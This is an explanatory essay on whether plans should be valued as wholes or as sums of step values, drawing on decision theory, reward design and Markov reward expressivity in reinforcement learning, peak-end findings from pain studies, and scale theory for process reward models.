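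Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reply that the puzzle remains even when there is no hidden difference. Suppose each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Each one then offers the same pleasure at the same risk, so none is a worse choice than the one before. An agent who maximizes expected utility and has stable preferences must therefore accept either every cigarette or none. Many people, however, think that smoking a few would be fine but smoking for a lifetime would not. If the risk were one in 100,000 per cigarette, someone who smoked 20 a day for 50 years would have a 97 percent chance of getting cancer.

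Quinn advised the self-torturer to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it. But on reaching that point, the self-torturer still prefers to take one more step, and under the usual theory of rational choice he has no reason to refuse. Tenenbaum and Raffman instead appeal to *vague projects*, which are not completed at any definite moment. Staying healthy is such a project. No single cigarette ruins it, but smoking at every opportunity does, so the requirement to take the means to one's ends applies to the whole series of choices.

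The smoking case supports the whole-first view better than the original puzzle does. Precise enough step values would solve the original puzzle, although errors too small to notice could still add up over a thousand steps. More precision doesn't help someone in the smoking case who rejects both smoking every cigarette and smoking none.

### A good plan with a doubtful first step

The opposite problem arises when the best plan starts with a step that the agent should perhaps not take. A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before an important job talk. The professor can write the review, but if she agrees to, she will never get round to it.

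| Plan | Result for the student | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Agree and write the review | First-rate job | 10 |
| Decline | Mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job | 5 |
| Agree and don't write the review | No job | 0 |

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made the case well known in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original version to Holly Smith, who published it in 1978 under the name Holly Goldman.

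*Possibilists* say that Professor Procrastinate ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best plan she could carry out. *Actualists* say that she ought to decline, because declining would actually turn out better than agreeing. The two sides agree on which plans are best and what she can do, but disagree about whether her own future failure should count as a fact about the situation.

The usual objection to possibilism is that following it can produce the worst outcome. If the student's life depended on the review, possibilism would still imply that Procrastinate ought to agree. Possibilists reply that there are two kinds of obligation. In their view, Procrastinate ought, without qualification, to agree and write the review, but given that she won't write it, she ought to decline. Similarly, they say a friend who knows her habits should tell her to decline, but only because that is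 the best the friend can do, just as one might give false directions to a child who always does the opposite of what he is told.

Actualism seems to excuse people too easily, since a bad habit can cancel an obligation. Its simplest version, which applies the same standard separately to single actions and to whole plans, also leads to conflicting obligations. Procrastinate ought to decline if we compare single actions, because 5 is more than 0, but she ought to agree and write the review if we compare whole plans, because 10 is more than 5. She cannot do both, so the judgment of either actions or plans has to take priority.

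Goldman later suggested considering only the plans that the agent would carry out if she now wanted to. If a firm decision today would get the review written, Procrastinate should agree. If no decision today would do that, the best plan is not open to her and she should decline. This seems the most useful answer for an agent who has to act, because it compares whole plans but leaves out those that depend on choices the agent cannot yet control.

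The same ambiguity affects step scores in reinforcement learning, where the value of an action depends on how the agent acts afterwards. Agreeing is worth 10 if the agent will act perfectly from then on, but 0 if it will follow its present policy. A score for the first step therefore has no clear meaning unless the later behavior is specified.

### Deriving step values from the whole

Judging plans first doesn't prevent anyone from assigning values to steps. One way, which came up with the additive theorems, is to reward each step for the amount by which it raises the utility u of the history so far. Bowling and colleagues write the reward for taking step t after history h as

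r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is the history h followed by t. For a plan that passes through histories h₁, h₂ and h₃, these rewards add up to

[u(h₁) − u(∅)] + [u(h₂) − u(h₁)] + [u(h₃) − u(h₂)] = u(h₃) − u(∅),

because every term in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the empty history ∅ has utility 0, the sum is the utility of the whole plan.

Suppose someone wants to renovate a kitchen by removing the old units, installing new ones and painting the walls. Removing the old units damages any fresh paint.

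| Plan | Utility after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Step values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip, install, paint | −4 | 6 | **9** | −4, +10, +3 |
| Paint, strip, install | 3 | −4 | 6 | +3, −7, +10 |

The step values add up to 9 and 6, as they should. But stripping lowers the value by 4 when it comes first and by 7 when it comes after painting, because it also removes the 3 that the paint added. A person who took the step with the highest immediate value would start by painting and end up with the worse kitchen.

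This method can need a lot of memory. With ten possible actions at each of six steps, the simplest case requires sixty step scores, but if each score depends on the full history, it requires 1,111,110. There are only 1,000,000 complete plans, so using step scores saves no work. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute them.

This method can fit any numerical valuation of plans, so the additive view is a substantial claim only when it limits what a step's value can depend on, as a Markov reward does.

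### Bonuses that cancel out

Often only the finished plan matters, and nobody has a firm view about the value of half a kitchen. We can then choose the utilities of the unfinished stages freely without changing any plan's total. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to use this freedom to help a learning agent. Their method is called *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds a bonus of

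γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Over a trajectory of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

All the intermediate potentials cancel, for the same reason as before. If the final state always has potential 0, every trajectory from the same start gains the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of plans, and therefore the best policy, stays the same.

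In the kitchen example, suppose the reward comes only at the end, 9 for the first plan and 6 for the second, with no discounting. Let the potential be 0 at the start, 4 for a stripped kitchen, 1 for an old kitchen with fresh paint, 7 for a kitchen that only needs painting, and 0 at the end of any plan. The first plan then earns bonuses of 4, 3 and −7, and the second earns 1, 3 and −4. Both sets add up to 0, so the first plan still ranks higher. But stripping now earns a larger bonus than painting at the first step, which makes the better plan easier to learn.

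Other kinds of bonus can change which plan is best. In one experiment from the 1990s, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. Under potential-based shaping, the penalty for riding away equals the bonus for riding back, apart from discounting. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, among bonuses that depend only on the action and the states before and after it, only potential-based ones are guaranteed not to change which plan is best if the designer knows nothing else about the task.

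The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. With this potential, the average shaped reward is exactly 0 for every best action and negative for every other action, so the agent can choose well by looking one step ahead. But anyone who knows that function has already compared all the ways the plan could continue.

In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a pretrained language model to supply the potentials. The model compares an agent's progress with a list of milestones for the task, and the highest milestone reached sets the potential, from 0 to 1. The model only has to recognize what the agent has already achieved, not forecast the outcome. Seven models, tested in two simulated environments, identified the highest milestone reached correctly about 75 percent of the time. Training with these potentials produced higher success rates than training on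 outcomes alone in all six comparisons, by 5 percentage points on average.

However, their main method lacks the guarantee because it discounts later bonuses more heavily than the formula requires, so the intermediate potentials no longer cancel. Suppose two successful runs of two steps have potentials of 0, 0.5, 1 and 0, 0, 1. Without discounting, the bonuses add up to 1 for both. If the second bonus is halved, the totals are 0.75 and 0.5. The method therefore favours early progress even when the outcomes are the same. Zhao and colleagues intend this, but the potentials now affect which plan is best, so mistakes in them matter more.

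### Whether whole plans are too many and too long to judge

The main practical objection to judging whole plans is that there are far too many of them. Pollock himself raises this objection. If 150 simple features of the world have value, a preference ranking of all their combinations would need at least 2³⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe, so no agent could store it.

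Pollock replies that an agent records a number for each simple feature and assumes by default that the value of a combination is the sum. When the sum is wrong, as with the pickle and the ice cream, the agent records a separate value for the combination, which overrides the sum. If such exceptions are rare, about 300 entries are enough.

When two exceptions overlap, the agent adds their values and subtracts the value of the part they share. Suppose a pickle followed by ice cream is worth 2, ice cream with chocolate sauce is worth 9, and ice cream alone is worth 5. A pickle followed by ice cream with sauce is then worth 2 + 9 − 5 = 6, because the first two values both include the ice cream. The list of exceptions stays manageable even if every pair of features interacts, since twenty features have only 190 pairs but more than a million combinations.

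This is a good reply, but it leaves much of the additive view in place, since sums become the normal case and judgments of whole plans only correct them. It also requires numerical values, because an agent cannot add up positions in a ranking. It fails if value often depends on many features at once, as in a proof, where a single false line can make all the others worthless.

Another reply is that nobody has to judge every possible plan. Pollock suggests that agents start from goals and build only plans that are likely to achieve them, which leaves a short list to compare. Long plans are still difficult to judge, because people tend to judge long sequences by a few of their moments, and a software agent may take hundreds of actions to fix one fault.

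Some recent systems do judge finished runs directly. The weighted criteria in *SWE-TRACE*, such as editing the right function or not repeating the same tests, give each run a score s that is a sum over criteria instead of steps. The final reward combines s with the result of the software tests:

- (1 − m)s if the run fails the tests
- m + (1 − m)s if it passes

The number m lies between 0.5 and 1. With m = 0.7, a failed run with an excellent score of 0.9 gets 0.27, while a successful run with a poor score of 0.1 gets 0.73. The scoring is a lexicographic rule in numerical form, because every success ranks above every failure and the criteria only decide the order within each group.

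To compare finished runs, the agent must first carry out every one of them, which takes 400 actions in the software environment for eight runs of 50 actions. SWE-TRACE reduces this number by applying the same judge to unfinished runs. At each step the agent proposes several actions, the judge scores the run so far with each proposal added, and the agent carries out only the one with the highest score. With eight proposals per step, a run of 50 actions takes 50 actions in the environment and 400 quick judgments. But the judge was trained on comparisons of completed runs, and a run that looks unpromising halfway may still turn out to be the best. Scoring unfinished runs therefore brings back the problem of temporary losses, which judging whole plans was meant to solve.

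Judging whole plans first doesn't guarantee a coherent ranking either. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study systems that learn a single score for each answer from many people's comparisons of whole answers. Suppose that, in the pooled judgments, answer A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. In the standard model, a win rate of two thirds requires a score difference of log 2. The three differences would have to add up to 3 log 2, but differences around a loop always add up to 0, so no scores fit. The cycle can arise even if each person's own ranking is coherent, just as majority voting among steps can produce a cycle among plans.

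A system that uses less detail can hide such cycles by treating different answers as the same, but it loses real distinctions between them. In tests on three sets of human preferences, Dong and colleagues found that total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

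## Does the worth of a step depend on the rest of the plan?

Suppose a plan has two steps, each either left (L) or right (R), and a good plan goes the same way twice. Then LL and RR are good, and LR and RL are bad. Many ordinary tasks have this form. For example, a programmer can write dates with the day first or the month first, but the code that saves a file and the code that reads it must use the same order.

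No step values can produce this ranking. Let a(L) and a(R) be the values of the two options at the first step, and b(L) and b(R) their values at the second. Together, the two good plans are worth

[a(L) + b(L)] + [a(R) + b(R)] = [a(L) + b(R)] + [a(R) + b(L)],

and the right-hand side is what the two bad plans are worth together. If LL and RR both beat LR and RL, the left-hand side would have to be larger. The ranking also violates separability, because left is the better second step after left and the worse one after right.

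The product, the minimum and the last score fail too, as does any other aggregation rule that never ranks a plan lower for having a higher-scoring step. Under such a rule, LL can beat LR only if left scores higher than right at the second step, and RR can beat RL only if right scores higher than left, so it can't produce both rankings.

A sum of step values ignores which steps happen together. Someone who flips a coin between LL and RR goes left half the time at each step, and so does someone who flips a coin between LR and RL. Each step happens equally often in both lotteries, so any sum of step values gives them the same expected value.

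A sum of step values can still rank plans correctly when the steps depend on each other. Suppose going left is worth 3 at either step, going right is worth 0, and going the same way twice adds a bonus. With a bonus of 1, LL is worth 7, the mixed plans 3 and RR 1, so the step values of 3 and 0 still put the plans in the right order. With a bonus of 4, RR is worth 4 and beats the mixed plans, and no step values give the right order. The sum fails in this example if the bonus is large enough to make right the better second step after going right first.

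### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel and colleagues studied how far this problem extends. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a Markov reward. Alice can describe the task in three ways:

- as a set of acceptable policies, which should all tie for best
- as an ordering of policies
- as an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length

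The orderings may leave some pairs unranked. Abel and colleagues prove that each kind of task includes some that no Markov reward can express in certain environments. In their main example, the agent must take different actions in two states. This is the left-right task with the names of the actions swapped in one state. Alice still cannot find a Markov reward for it if she chooses another discount factor or changes how actions lead from one state to the next. The same problem arises on a grid when the task is to pick any direction and always move that way.

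A looser standard helps in some cases. Suppose only RR is unacceptable. No reward can make the other three plans tie for best, because left and right would then need equal rewards at each step, and RR would tie too. But if the acceptable plans only have to beat RR, a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right works, because LL scores 2, the mixed plans score 1, and RR scores 0.

Alice can also find out whether her task has a suitable reward. To get a policy's value, we multiply the reward for each action in each state by the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action there, and add up the results. The value is therefore linear in the rewards, so each requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality with the rewards as unknowns. The algorithm looks for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities with the largest possible margin. Alice can use those rewards if the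 margin is positive; otherwise, no suitable reward exists.

The algorithm only has to compare the acceptable policies with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, but no policy has more than eight neighbours. These comparisons are enough because we can improve any unacceptable policy one state at a time until it is optimal. That path passes through a neighbour before it reaches the acceptable set, so the starting policy is no better than that neighbour, which the comparisons have already shown to be worse than the acceptable policies.

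The test takes time polynomial in the length of Alice's description, but that description can be very long because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. If the rewards can take only finitely many values, such as 0 and 1, a version of the problem is NP-hard.

To see how often tasks fail the test, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings. The environments were small, usually with four states and three actions. The settings differed in the number of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the environment, and the number and variety of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets that had one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. This is expected because if two policies tie for best, so does every mixture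 of their choices. If the two policies differ in four states, and the agent visits all four whatever it does, then 14 other policies must tie with them.

Random sets of policies are a poor guide to what people want from an agent. Someone who accepts two policies usually has a reason that also covers similar ones, so real tasks may be easier to express than these results suggest. The method worked on a more natural task in a second experiment, where an agent had to cross a small grid with a fire in it and 35 percent of its moves slipped sideways. The two acceptable policies were very cautious near the fire. Abel and colleagues computed a reward for them, and the agent quickly learned to follow one of the two. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour.

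### Recording the past in the state

A defender of Markov rewards can reply that the left-right task looks impossible only because the state leaves out the first move. If the second state records that move, a reward of 1 for repeating the direction and 0 for changing it expresses the task. When states record earlier moves in this way, summed rewards can reproduce any numerical valuation of plans, as can the history-dependent rewards that the whole-first view allows.

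The reply is correct, but it requires us to value each step together with the steps before it. The value of "go left after going left" is the same in every plan, but the value of "go left" still varies. The first move earns nothing in either direction, so a judge who sees only that move has no basis for a score.

How much the state must record varies greatly between tasks. Haskell gives a criterion for the smallest sufficient memory. Two histories can share a memory if they end in the same state, are equally good whenever the same plan follows both, and remain equivalent after any further step is added to both. Suppose the task is to go the same way ten times, and a plan that ever changes direction is worthless. After nine moves there are 512 possible histories, but the agent only needs to know whether it has always gone left, always gone right or already changed direction. If the task is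 instead to use each of ten tools at most once, the agent must remember which tools it has used, and there are 1,024 possible sets.

A larger memory also requires more data. With 10,240 observations of a step, a learner has on average more than 3,000 for each value of a three-value memory, but only 10 for each value of a 1,024-value memory. A learner can generalize from one case to another only by assuming that the cases are alike, and the left-right task shows how that assumption can fail. This is why Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the whole history are a reasonable target for learning.

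Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, avoids memory by using several rewards and setting a minimum for the total of each. In the left-right task, we could give a plan 1 point for going left at the first step and 1 point for going right at the second. LL and RR then score 1, LR scores 2 and RL scores 0, so a plan is acceptable if its total lies between 0.5 and 1.5. (The upper limit is a minimum on a second reward with the opposite sign.)

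Miura proves that such limits can separate any set of acceptable policies from the rest, as long as no policy randomizes and no acceptable policy has the same expected visits as an unacceptable one. This may require as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies. The limits apply only to expected totals, so an agent that flips a coin between LR and RL passes with an expected total of 1, even though it changes direction every time. Because the limits only divide policies into two groups, they don't rank the acceptable ones.

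### One task in several environments

Even when a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. Abel and colleagues prove this with an example that we can picture as a robot in one of two buildings, each with two rooms, A and B, and two buttons. In the first building, the green button keeps the robot in its room and the red button moves it to the other. In the second building, the buttons do the opposite. The robot is equally likely to start in either room, and its task in both buildings is to press green in room A and red in room B.

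In the first building, a robot that does this ends up staying in room A, so a reward for being in A expresses the task. In the second building it ends up in room B, so the reward has to favour B. No single reward based on which room the robot is in can express the task in both buildings.

However, the proof covers only rewards for states. If the reward can depend on the action, giving 1 for the correct button and 0 for the other works in both buildings. More generally, if exactly one action is acceptable in each state, rewarding that action expresses the task in every environment where an agent following the acceptable policy can reach all the states. (No reward can separate two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches.) Abel and colleagues suspect that similar conflicts exist for rewards that depend on actions, but this example does not show that. The result is mainly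 a warning about rewards for reaching states, which rely on assumptions about how the agent gets there. Rewarding actions avoids those assumptions, but the designer must already know the right action in every state.

The algorithm handles several known environments by combining the inequalities for all of them. It can't help with an environment the designer did not foresee.

### Aims with different discount factors

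The worth of a step can also depend on when it happens, if an agent combines several aims. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, because the person cares mostly about playing now. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9, because its benefits come later anyway. If we add the two discounted sums, the plans have these values:

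| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | **3.20** |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the person faces the same table and puts off work again. By always choosing what looks best, they end up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

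Each aim is consistent by itself, and the inconsistency comes from averaging them. Suppose two aims with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 have equal weight and agree on what each reward is worth when it arrives. A reward at the second step then counts for (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.70 of the same reward at the first. At the third step it counts for (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53, which is 0.757 of its weight at the second. The ratio keeps rising towards 0.9, because the aim with the 0.5 discount factor soon adds almost nothing to the weight of distant rewards.

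The ranking can therefore change as time passes, as it can under other discount schedules that break stationarity. At the start, the agent prefers a reward of 14 at the third step, worth 7.42 after discounting, to a reward of 10 at the second, worth 7.00. When the second step arrives, the 14 is worth only 0.70 × 14 = 9.8, so the agent prefers the 10.

Pitis proves that no way of combining the aims avoids this while keeping Markov rewards. The theorem assumes that each aim and the combined preference satisfy the axioms of expected utility and are dynamically consistent. It also assumes that the combination is indifferent whenever every aim is, gives every aim some influence, and works for any set of aims.

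The proof uses a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, which implies that the combined value must be a weighted sum of the values that the aims assign, with fixed weights. If two futures differ only in how much work gets done, the play aim assigns them equal value, so the combined preference must discount the difference by 0.9, as the work aim does. If they differ only in play, it must discount the difference by 0.5, so no single discount factor for the step fits both cases. The conflict disappears if all the aims have the same discount factor.

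This case is milder than the left-right task because, on the first day, the value of a plan is still a sum of step values and the ranking satisfies separability. The only change needed is that step values depend on the date as well as the action, since a day of play loses value faster with delay than a day of work does.

The remedy is to shrink each aim's weight by its own discount factor every day. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Starting work now is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing for one more day first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the person keeps to the plan. An agent that does this only has to store one number for each aim rather than a full history. If the discount factors are constant, as they are here, a count of the days is enough.

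The drawback, which Pitis acknowledges, is that the preferences of the first day now govern every later day, even if the person or people the agent serves have since changed their minds. Pitis therefore suggests letting the old weights fade. In a variant of the example, the person gradually comes to value playing once every ten days. By the standards of the first day, deciding afresh each day is worth 2.635, while sticking to the original plan forever is worth 3.200. Keeping 90 percent of the inherited weights each day and taking the rest from current preferences is worth 3.105, and the person still ends up playing every ten days. This seems a sensible compromise, although it gives up strict agreement over time and requires someone to choose how fast the weights fade.

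### How people judge painful episodes

People's judgments of whole experiences often differ from any sum of the moments. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) describe *temporal monotonicity*, the principle that adding a painful moment to an experience makes it worse and adding a pleasant one makes it better. The principle seems hard to reject, and a sum satisfies it as long as painful moments have negative values and pleasant ones have positive values.

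In an experiment by Carol Varey and Daniel Kahneman, people read series of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, which another person had supposedly given every five minutes during something unpleasant. Two of the series were identical except for an extra five minutes at the end:

| Ratings | Sum | Mean | Average of worst and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |

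People judged the longer series much less unpleasant, although it contained more discomfort. Across all the series, the worst and last ratings together accounted for 94 percent of the variance in the judgments, and duration added only 3 percentage points. The tendency to judge an experience by its most intense and final moments is now called the *peak-end rule*. Under this rule, the effect of a moment depends on the rest of the series. Adding a final discomfort rating of 4 makes the series 2, 5, 8 less unpleasant overall but makes the series 2, 3 more unpleasant.

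Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues tested whether people would choose more pain for themselves in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993). In one trial, 32 male students held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the longer trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which most still found unpleasant. The order of the trials varied. The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 picked the longer one.

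The pattern of choices fits the peak-end rule. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell during the extra half-minute, 17 chose the longer trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, 6 chose the shorter one. In a second experiment without moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial, so rating the discomfort did not cause the effect. Shadmehr (2013) points to a similar pattern in physical effort, where people preferred a force that tapered off even though they had to produce it for longer.

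People also neglect duration outside the laboratory, when they judge medical procedures. In 1996, Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman reported on patients who rated their pain during a procedure and judged the total pain afterwards. Those judgments correlated strongly with the worst pain and the pain of the last three minutes, but patients did not remember long procedures as especially bad. Colonoscopies in an early part of this work lasted from 4 to 69 minutes.

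Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) then ran a randomized trial with 682 patients, reported in *Memories of colonoscopy*. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the colonoscope resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable but less painful than the rest of the procedure.

| | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
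| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Duration in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The gentler ending improved patients' memories of the procedure, but the trial does not show that they preferred more pain. The extended procedure was less than a minute longer on average, and average pain multiplied by duration was roughly the same for both groups. The unadjusted difference in return rates could be due to chance. After adjusting for patients' medical history, the reason for the procedure and its findings, Redelmeier and colleagues estimated that the odds of returning were 41 percent higher after the extended procedure (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 96 percent).

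Average discomfort was the best single predictor of remembered discomfort, with a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.44 for the worst moment, 0.33 for the last three minutes and 0.10 for duration. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, a 2022 meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, covered 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and later judgments, about as strong as for the overall average. The effect of duration was close to zero. The evidence that people neglect duration is therefore stronger than the evidence that the peak-end rule predicts their judgments better than a plain average. Both rules conflict with summing the discomfort, because an extra mild moment adds to the total but can lower both the average and the peak-end score.

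The peak-end rule has other limits. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes one study in which the influence of peaks and ends weakened somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event. In another, with samples from three countries, people's judgments of whole days tracked their average mood, weighted by duration, and depended little on how the day ended. Back (2025) reports that peak and end effects on judgments of well-being also depend on how the question is worded.

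### Preferences for improving sequences

People also care about the order in which good things will come. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (1993), Loewenstein and Prelec found that the usual assumption of impatience fails when people choose between explicit sequences. Someone who would rather have a single fancy dinner sooner than later may still save it for last if they are also scheduling a plainer one. Loewenstein and Sicherman (1991) found that 83 percent of respondents preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. If the salary changes by $1,000 a year and the interest rate is 5 percent, this choice costs almost $900 in present value, because someone with the falling salary could save the early surplus and earn interest on it. In the four studies in *Preference for increasing wages* (2013), published in *Judgment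 and Decision Making*, the preference for rising pay was stronger when the payments were larger.

People can prefer plans that improve over time and still value a plan by adding up its steps, if later steps have larger weights. Dan Ariely found that people rated a rising series of painful stimuli (2, 3, 4, 5, 6) as worse than a constant one (4, 4, 4, 4, 4), and the constant one as worse than a falling one (6, 5, 4, 3, 2). All three series add up to 20, but if the last stimulus counts double, the totals are 26, 24 and 22, which matches people's ranking.

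Loewenstein and Prelec's finding that separability also fails is the stronger evidence against a sum. Suppose someone has one concert ticket to use on either of the next two weekends. If the third weekend is empty, they may prefer to go on the second, to have something to look forward to. If there is a party on the third weekend, they may prefer to go on the first, to spread out the treats. In each case the third weekend is the same in both plans, yet it changes which plan they prefer. A sum that values each weekend separately can't reproduce both preferences, however it weights the weekends.

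### Memory and value

The cold-water results are better evidence of how people evaluate past pain than of what makes pain bad. After choosing, the students tended to say that the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall and had been less cold at its worst. Both statements were wrong, because the longer trial included everything in the shorter one and more. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would keep a hand in the water, but they did not test this.

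Forgetting explains only part of this. On average, the students knew which trial had lasted longer but did not use this when choosing. The people in Varey and Kahneman's experiment could see every rating and still preferred the series with more discomfort. People therefore seem to judge a long sequence by a few representative moments, even when they can see all of it. A direct verdict on a plan may leave out most of its steps, which is a reason for caution about the whole-first view.

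A better memory can still have value of its own. Of the patients who ranked their colonoscopy the worst in a list of unpleasant experiences, 45 percent returned for another, compared with 64 percent of those who ranked it the least bad. This is a correlation, but if a gentler ending leads more people to return for screening, a few extra minutes of mild discomfort may be worth it. The additive view can account for this by counting the later benefit as part of the plan.

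Choices between future salaries or dinners are better evidence about value, because people can see the whole sequence and have nothing to remember. Some of these choices may also be mistakes, as when someone gives up money to get a rising salary but could have produced the same pattern by saving. But looking forward to a good dinner is pleasant in itself, and a plain dinner can be disappointing after an excellent one. If these feelings explain the preferences, the value of a plan may still be the sum of how its moments feel, but the same dinner adds different amounts to different plans. Scoring each event without regard to its place in the plan would miss this difference.

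## What do step scores measure?

*PRISM* (2026), a method for choosing among a language model's solutions, labels each step correct, neutral or incorrect and scores these 1, 0.5 and 0. The labels only place neutral somewhere between the other two, so the 0.5 is a choice. At that value, a solution with five correct and five incorrect steps ties with a solution of ten neutral steps. If a neutral step counted as 0.4, the mixed solution would rank higher, and at 0.6 the neutral one would. PRISM gives neutral steps partial credit because long solutions contain many of them and would otherwise score too low. That is a reason to want a certain ranking, but it doesn't establish how far neutral is from correct.

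### Scales and the rules they allow

Averaging ranks has the same problem, because only the order of the ranks is meaningful. Suppose reviewers rank steps from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and no step has rank 3. A plan with ranks (1, 4) has a higher mean than one with ranks (2, 2), 2.5 to 2. Relabeling every 2 as 3 keeps the steps in the same order, but the second plan then has the higher mean, 3 to 2.5.

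In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which relabellings of the scores preserve their information. An aggregation rule suits a scale if no such relabelling changes the ranking of plans. In the 1970s economists worked out which rules meet this condition when the scores are people's levels of welfare, and their theorems apply equally to scores for the steps of a plan. The theorems apply when the number of steps is fixed and the rule gives a complete ranking for every combination of scores. The rule must also rank a plan higher if it is better at every step, and order any two plans using only their own scores.

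| What the scores contain | Relabelling that changes nothing | Rule that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ranks for each step | Any that keeps the order, chosen step by step | One step decides |
| Numbers with a separate unit and zero for each step | Rescale and shift each step's scores separately | One step decides |
| Ranks on a common scale | Any that keeps the order, the same for all steps | One position decides, such as the worst score |
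| Numbers with a common unit but separate zeros | Rescale all scores together, shift each step's separately | Sum |
| Positive numbers with a true zero but separate units | Rescale each step's scores separately | Product |
| Calibrated probabilities | None | Any |

The "one step decides" result for separate ranks is Arrow's theorem applied to steps. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring how far apart scores are within each step does not help if we can't compare those distances across steps. When we compare two plans, each step has only two scores. Because each step's unit and zero are arbitrary, we can rescale the better score to 1 and the worse to 0, leaving only their order.

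The rules for a common scale, a common unit and a true zero also assume that swapping the scores of two steps makes no difference to a plan's ranking. For ranks on a common scale, Kevin Roberts showed in 1980 that the score in one fixed position, such as the worst, second worst or best, then decides which plan ranks higher. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers had shown in 1977 that adding separability and a rule that improving any step improves the plan leaves only leximin and its mirror image, which starts from the best scores.

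D'Aspremont and Gevers also derived the sum from a common unit. Plans (2, 3) and (1, 4), which have equal sums, illustrate the idea of their proof. Because each step's zero is arbitrary, we can subtract 1 from both first scores and 3 from both second scores, which gives (1, 0) and (0, 1). These differ only by a swap, so the plans tie. In the same way, (2, 3) ties with (0.5, 4.5). The plan (1, 5), which has a higher sum, is better than (0.5, 4.5) at both steps, so it also beats (2, 3).

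When each step is scored in its own unit, ranking plans by the sum of their scores can give different results in different units. Plan (2, 8) beats (5, 4) by 10 to 9, but if we measure the first step in units half as large, the plans become (4, 8) and (10, 4), and the second wins by 14 to 12. The products keep their order, with 16 against 20 before the change and 32 against 40 after it. In 1989, János Aczél and the mathematician Fred Roberts studied functions that merge several scores into one. If a change of units may only multiply the merged score by a constant, all steps count alike, and equal scores merge into their common value, the only possible function is the *geometric mean*, the nth root of the product of n scores. Scores that all equal 1 merge into 1. Changing one of them to k must multiply the result by some number m(k), which is the same for every step. Changing all n scores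 to k therefore gives m(k)ⁿ. Since equal scores merge into their common value, m(k)ⁿ must equal k, so m(k) is the nth root of k.

The product and the geometric mean of the step scores always rank plans with the same number of steps in the same order. When plans vary in length, the two rankings can differ, because the geometric mean corrects for length.

A process reward model scores every step on the same scale from 0 to 1. If the model is calibrated, so that steps with a score of 0.8 are correct 80 percent of the time, the scores are probabilities and any rule for combining them remains possible. If only the order of the scores is reliable, plans can still be ranked by their minimum score but not by their product, which depends on the exact values. For example, the earlier plans with scores of (0.5, 0.9, 0.9) and (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) have products of 0.405 and 0.343, so the first plan ranks higher.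 If the model had scored the first plan's first step 0.4 instead of 0.5, the order of the step scores would be the same, but the first plan's product would be 0.324 and the second plan would rank higher.

### Correctness and promise

Even a calibrated probability is of little use unless we know which event it refers to. A process reward model may estimate *correctness*, the chance that a step contains no error, or *promise*, the chance that the solution will reach the right answer from that point.

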